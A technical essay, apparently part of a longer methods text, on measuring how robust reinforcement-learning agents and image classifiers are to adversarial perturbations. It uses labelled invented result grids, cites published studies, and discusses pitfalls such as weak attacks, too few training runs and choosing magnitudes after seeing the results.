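Reward-preserving attacks are, by design, weakest in the states where a disturbance does the most harm, which are also the states a real attacker would choose. An agent may need to train this way to learn to cross the bridge at all, but it then gets the least practice against strong attacks where it most needs it. HalfCheetah gives little indication of how serious this risk would be, because few of its states resemble a bridge.

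## How can one tell whether a trained agent is specialised?

One agent's results can show that it is specialised in the absolute sense, but showing specialisation in the relative sense requires comparing it with other agents. One suitable test is to train several agents at different constant magnitudes and one on sampled magnitudes, keeping the rest of the training the same. The tester then attacks every agent at zero, at each training magnitude, at values between them and at values above the largest.

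### The train-by-test grid

The results form a grid with one row per agent and one column per test magnitude. The returns below are invented, and the table leaves out magnitudes at which no agent trained.

| Agent | Tested at 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.05 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,667 |
| Trained at 0.10 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 6,667 |
| Trained at 0.15 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 7,000 | 6,167 |
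| Sampled | 8,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 | 7,333 |

Each row is an agent's robustness profile. The agents trained at 0.10 and 0.15 are specialised in the absolute sense, because each does worse at 0.05 than at its own training magnitude. The agent trained at 0.05 is specialised only in the relative sense. Its return is the best in its own column and the worst in the other two, but it falls steadily as the attack gets stronger.

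It is also useful to test at magnitudes missing from the table. Testing at zero measures how much performance the agent loses to robustness when there is no attack. Testing between the training magnitudes can expose an agent that handles a few magnitudes but fails between them, like the rule in the two-state example that reversed the sign only near zero. Testing above the largest training magnitude shows how suddenly protection ends.

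Testing agents at additional magnitudes takes little compute. Suppose a HalfCheetah study trains ten agents in each of four ways, for 30 million steps each. Testing all 40 agents at seven magnitudes, with 20 episodes of 1,000 steps at each, takes 5.6 million steps, less than half a per cent of the 1.2 billion used for training. The compute needed rises sharply only if the tester has to train a separate attacker for every agent and magnitude.

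For classifiers, Sridhar and colleagues published a grid of this kind, but it has no row for sampled magnitudes. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and sampled the magnitude in every row, drawing it uniformly between 0 and a maximum that doubled from one row to the next. Neither grid can therefore be used to compare constant with sampled magnitudes.

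The columns of the 2019 grid covered 32 attacks of five types, including an "elastic" attack that warps the image. Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other types. Measuring robustness with only the training attack would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

### Loss against the best specialist

To measure how much an agent gives up by not being a specialist, the tester can subtract its return from the best constant-trained agent's return at the same magnitude:

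loss(π, η) = max J(π_k, η) − J(π, η), over the constant-trained agents π_k

The agent that performs best at a given test magnitude isn't always the one trained at that magnitude. Sridhar and colleagues' best classifier was often one trained at a higher strength than the test strength. The loss is a measurable version of regret that compares an agent with the best available specialist, because the best policy is unknown. If the specialists were badly trained, the loss will be too small or even negative.

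The next table gives the losses for the invented grid and adds a second sampled agent, which faced weak attacks more often in training. The second agent's returns are 8,900, 7,900 and 5,500.

| Agent | Loss at 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Mean loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.05 | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,333 | 5,000 |
| Trained at 0.10 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| Trained at 0.15 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,833 | 4,000 |
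| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Sampled, mostly weak | 100 | 100 | 1,500 | 567 | 1,500 |

The mean loss is how much an operator gives up on average by using one agent for all three strengths, if they are equally common. The worst loss is the most an operator could give up by not knowing which specialist to use. The second sampled agent has a lower mean loss but a higher worst loss, so which agent to choose depends on whether the operator knows how often each strength occurs.

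Two published scores for classifiers use a similar comparison. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) divide the sum of a network's accuracies at six attack sizes by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training achieved at those sizes. With the returns above, the first sampled agent would score 22,000/24,000, or 92%, and the second would score 93%. This score ranks agents in the same order as their mean return does and can hide a large loss at one strength.

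One can measure specialisation to an attack type by comparing the score against that type with the average score against other types. In one experiment, increasing the training magnitude of an ℓ∞ attack from 4 to 16 grey levels raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score against six other types of attack from 42.3 to 37.5.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares the area under a network's whole accuracy curve with the area under a "defense frontier". For each image, the frontier uses the network that withstands the largest perturbation. This standard is stricter than the best specialist at each strength because it can use a different network for every image.

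### From a fixed-length profile to a budget profile

A real attacker is usually free to use any disturbance up to a limit, so the tester can estimate the return under a budget of η by taking the lowest return at any tested magnitude up to η:

B(π, η) = min J(π, η′), over tested magnitudes η′ ≤ η

Suppose that, with no attack, the agent trained at 0.15 returns 7,500 and the first sampled agent returns 9,000:

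| Agent and attack | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.15, fixed length | 7,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Trained at 0.15, budget | 7,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sampled, fixed length | 9,000 | 8,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Sampled, budget | 9,000 | 8,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 |

The dip at 0.05 lowers the specialist's curve at every budget from 0.05 up. The specialist beats the sampled agent by 1,000 under a fixed-length attack of 0.15, but loses by 1,000 under a budget of 0.15, because the attacker can then use a disturbance of 0.05.

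Apart from sampling error, the converted figure is an upper limit on the return under the strongest attack within the budget, because an attacker could use an untested magnitude, change the length at every step or find a better direction. The gap can be large. For the collapsed CIFAR-10 network in Teymourian and colleagues' study, the single-step results convert to an accuracy of 38.2% for a budget of 5/255, but a multi-step attack with that budget reduced accuracy to zero.

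The lowest of several noisy averages also tends to be too low. If an agent's true return were the same at six magnitudes and each average had a standard error of 300, the lowest would fall about 380 below the true return on average. Running new episodes at the magnitude that gave the lowest return removes this bias.

Scionis and colleagues obtain budget profiles for classifiers more directly. They use attacks to search for the smallest perturbation of each image that fools the network. Accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of images whose smallest such perturbation is longer than ε. To detect absolute specialisation, a tester also has to keep the fixed-length results.

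### Testing at only one strength

The idea of plotting performance against perturbation size dates back at least to *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), which defined a curve showing a classifier's error rate at each size. But *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on robustness gave results for only one size.

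Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that their ranking depended on the perturbation size used in testing. Standard adversarial training had the lowest error rate at 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%), where a method based on a robust loss had an error rate of 73%. They also proved that for any two sets of test sizes with no size in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every size in the first set and the other does better at every size in the second.

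Published rankings change in the same way. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and ten ImageNet classifiers at budgets other than the standard ones. In the ℓ2 ranking, 17 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places, and in the ℓ∞ ranking all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two. Only one pair of ℓ∞ curves crossed above the standard budget, which suggests that most changes in the ℓ∞ ranking occurred at smaller budgets.

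A full curve can also show signs of specialisation. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for two networks trained at 0.1, one on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just far enough to resist the training attack. An agent whose return drops sharply just above its training magnitude may be specialised in the same way, although a task can also become much harder at that point for other reasons.

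*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides software that tests a trained agent at several budgets and reports the area under its return curve. The paper describes current practice as fragmented, with most studies using their own code, budgets and measures. Its benchmark covers a lunar-landing game and a driving simulator, and its defences process observations after training. Repeating such a test on agents trained at different magnitudes would fill in the rows of a grid of training magnitude against test budget.

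### Attacks that are too weak

A profile can look flat because the attack is poor. The clearest example is the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on sampled magnitudes, which resisted single steps towards the class it considered least likely but not many small ones. They also tried a multi-step attack that moved the image away from its true class. Both multi-step attacks changed each pixel by up to one grey level per step, for 20 steps at ε = 16. The table gives the percentages classified correctly:

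| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, one step | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Sampled, many steps to least likely class | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, many steps to least likely class | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Sampled, many steps from true class | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Ordinary, many steps from true class | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

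A tester who used only the single-step attack would conclude that training with sampled magnitudes had made the network almost equally robust at strengths from 2 to 16. But under the multi-step attack that moves away from the true class, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at every strength. The two multi-step attacks also gave very different results, so even a multi-step test needs more than one kind of attack, and the tester should report the worst result.

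All three attacks in Schott and colleagues' HalfCheetah study, including the random one, perturb the observation in a single step. A multi-step attack could recompute the gradient several times and rescale the disturbance to length η after each step. This would test whether agents trained with randomly sampled magnitudes keep their wider robustness when the attack direction is better chosen.

Learned attackers can be stronger still. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that early robust training methods for agents failed against stronger attacks, which led researchers to train attackers by reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested their agents against a large, varied population of adaptive attackers, which are fitted to the agent under test. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment,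 cites earlier findings that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the test procedure.

### Directions computed for another policy

An attack can have the right length and still be weak because its direction suits a different policy. If the angle between the attack's direction and the most harmful one is θ, the critic's estimate falls by about

η‖g‖₂ cos θ

where g is the gradient for the agent under test. At an angle of 60 degrees, a disturbance of 0.15 does only as much harm as a well-aimed one of 0.075. The agent then appears to withstand attacks twice as strong as it really can.

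Comparisons between agents are less reliable if the angle differs among them. If a tester computes all the directions from the agent as it was before adversarial training, the agent whose policy has changed most since then will probably face the worst-aimed attacks and may look the most robust.

Schott and colleagues' formula takes the gradient through their reference policy, the lagging copy of the agent. If the final tests also used that copy, the error may be small, because the copy stays close to the agent. Recomputing the directions from each final agent would remove this uncertainty.

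Borrowing a multi-step attack from another model is especially risky, because Kurakin and colleagues found that such attacks transfer between networks somewhat less well than single-step ones. Borrowed attacks are still a useful extra check. If they do more harm than an attack computed from the agent's own gradients, as they did in Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the agent has probably learned to misdirect the gradient attack.

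### Too few training runs

Two agents trained in the same way can differ because each run starts from different random weights and has different experiences. Measuring this variation requires more training runs, because more test episodes only make the estimate of one agent's return more precise.

Suppose returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 800. With three runs per method, as in the 2026 HalfCheetah study, two averages must differ by about 1,800 to be significantly different at the 5% level in a standard t-test. With ten runs, a difference of about 750 is enough. The specialist's lead of 1,000 at magnitude 0.15 in the invented grid would therefore not be significant with three runs, but probably would be with ten.

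The word "seed" can obscure how many agents were trained. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it may control training, testing or both. Mohan and colleagues' usage example tests one trained agent with three seeds, which vary the test episodes but don't add training runs. A report should therefore give the number of independently trained agents separately from the number of episodes.

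The choice of statistic also affects how many runs are needed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the lowest return and the averages of the worst 1% and 5% of returns, because an average over all episodes can hide occasional failures. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return was 4,164 for the paper's own method, Advis, and 4,045 for the older method RADIAL, with standard deviations of 529 and 1,099. The difference of 119 is therefore weak evidence that Advis is better. The study also varies the attack budget.

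### Magnitudes chosen after the results

A researcher who sees the whole grid before choosing which columns to report can support almost any conclusion. The invented specialist trained at 0.15 beats the first sampled agent by 1,000 at that magnitude but loses to it by 3,500 at 0.05. Both figures are correct, but neither alone shows how the two agents compare across the range of magnitudes.

In their study of transfer between perturbation types, Kang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on purpose. They selected ranges of different difficulty for different attacks, and this made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results. They recommend two rules for setting a range:

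1. At the smallest magnitude, an adversarially trained network should be about as accurate as an ordinary network on undisturbed images.
2. At the largest, the attack should greatly reduce accuracy even after adversarial training, or change images enough to confuse people.

For an agent, the lower end could be a magnitude at which adversarial training preserves nearly all of the ordinary return, and the upper end could be a magnitude at which even agents trained at that magnitude do badly. The researcher can find both ends with a few pilot runs, as long as they leave those runs out of the final comparison.

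The spacing between magnitudes also affects the mean. In their appendix, Schott and colleagues test magnitudes of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. A plain average would give half the weight to magnitudes of 0.05 or less, although they cover only a quarter of the range. The area under the return curve gives them a quarter of the weight. Either method can be reasonable, depending on which attacks the designer expects, but the researcher should choose the method, magnitudes, attacks and number of runs before seeing the results.
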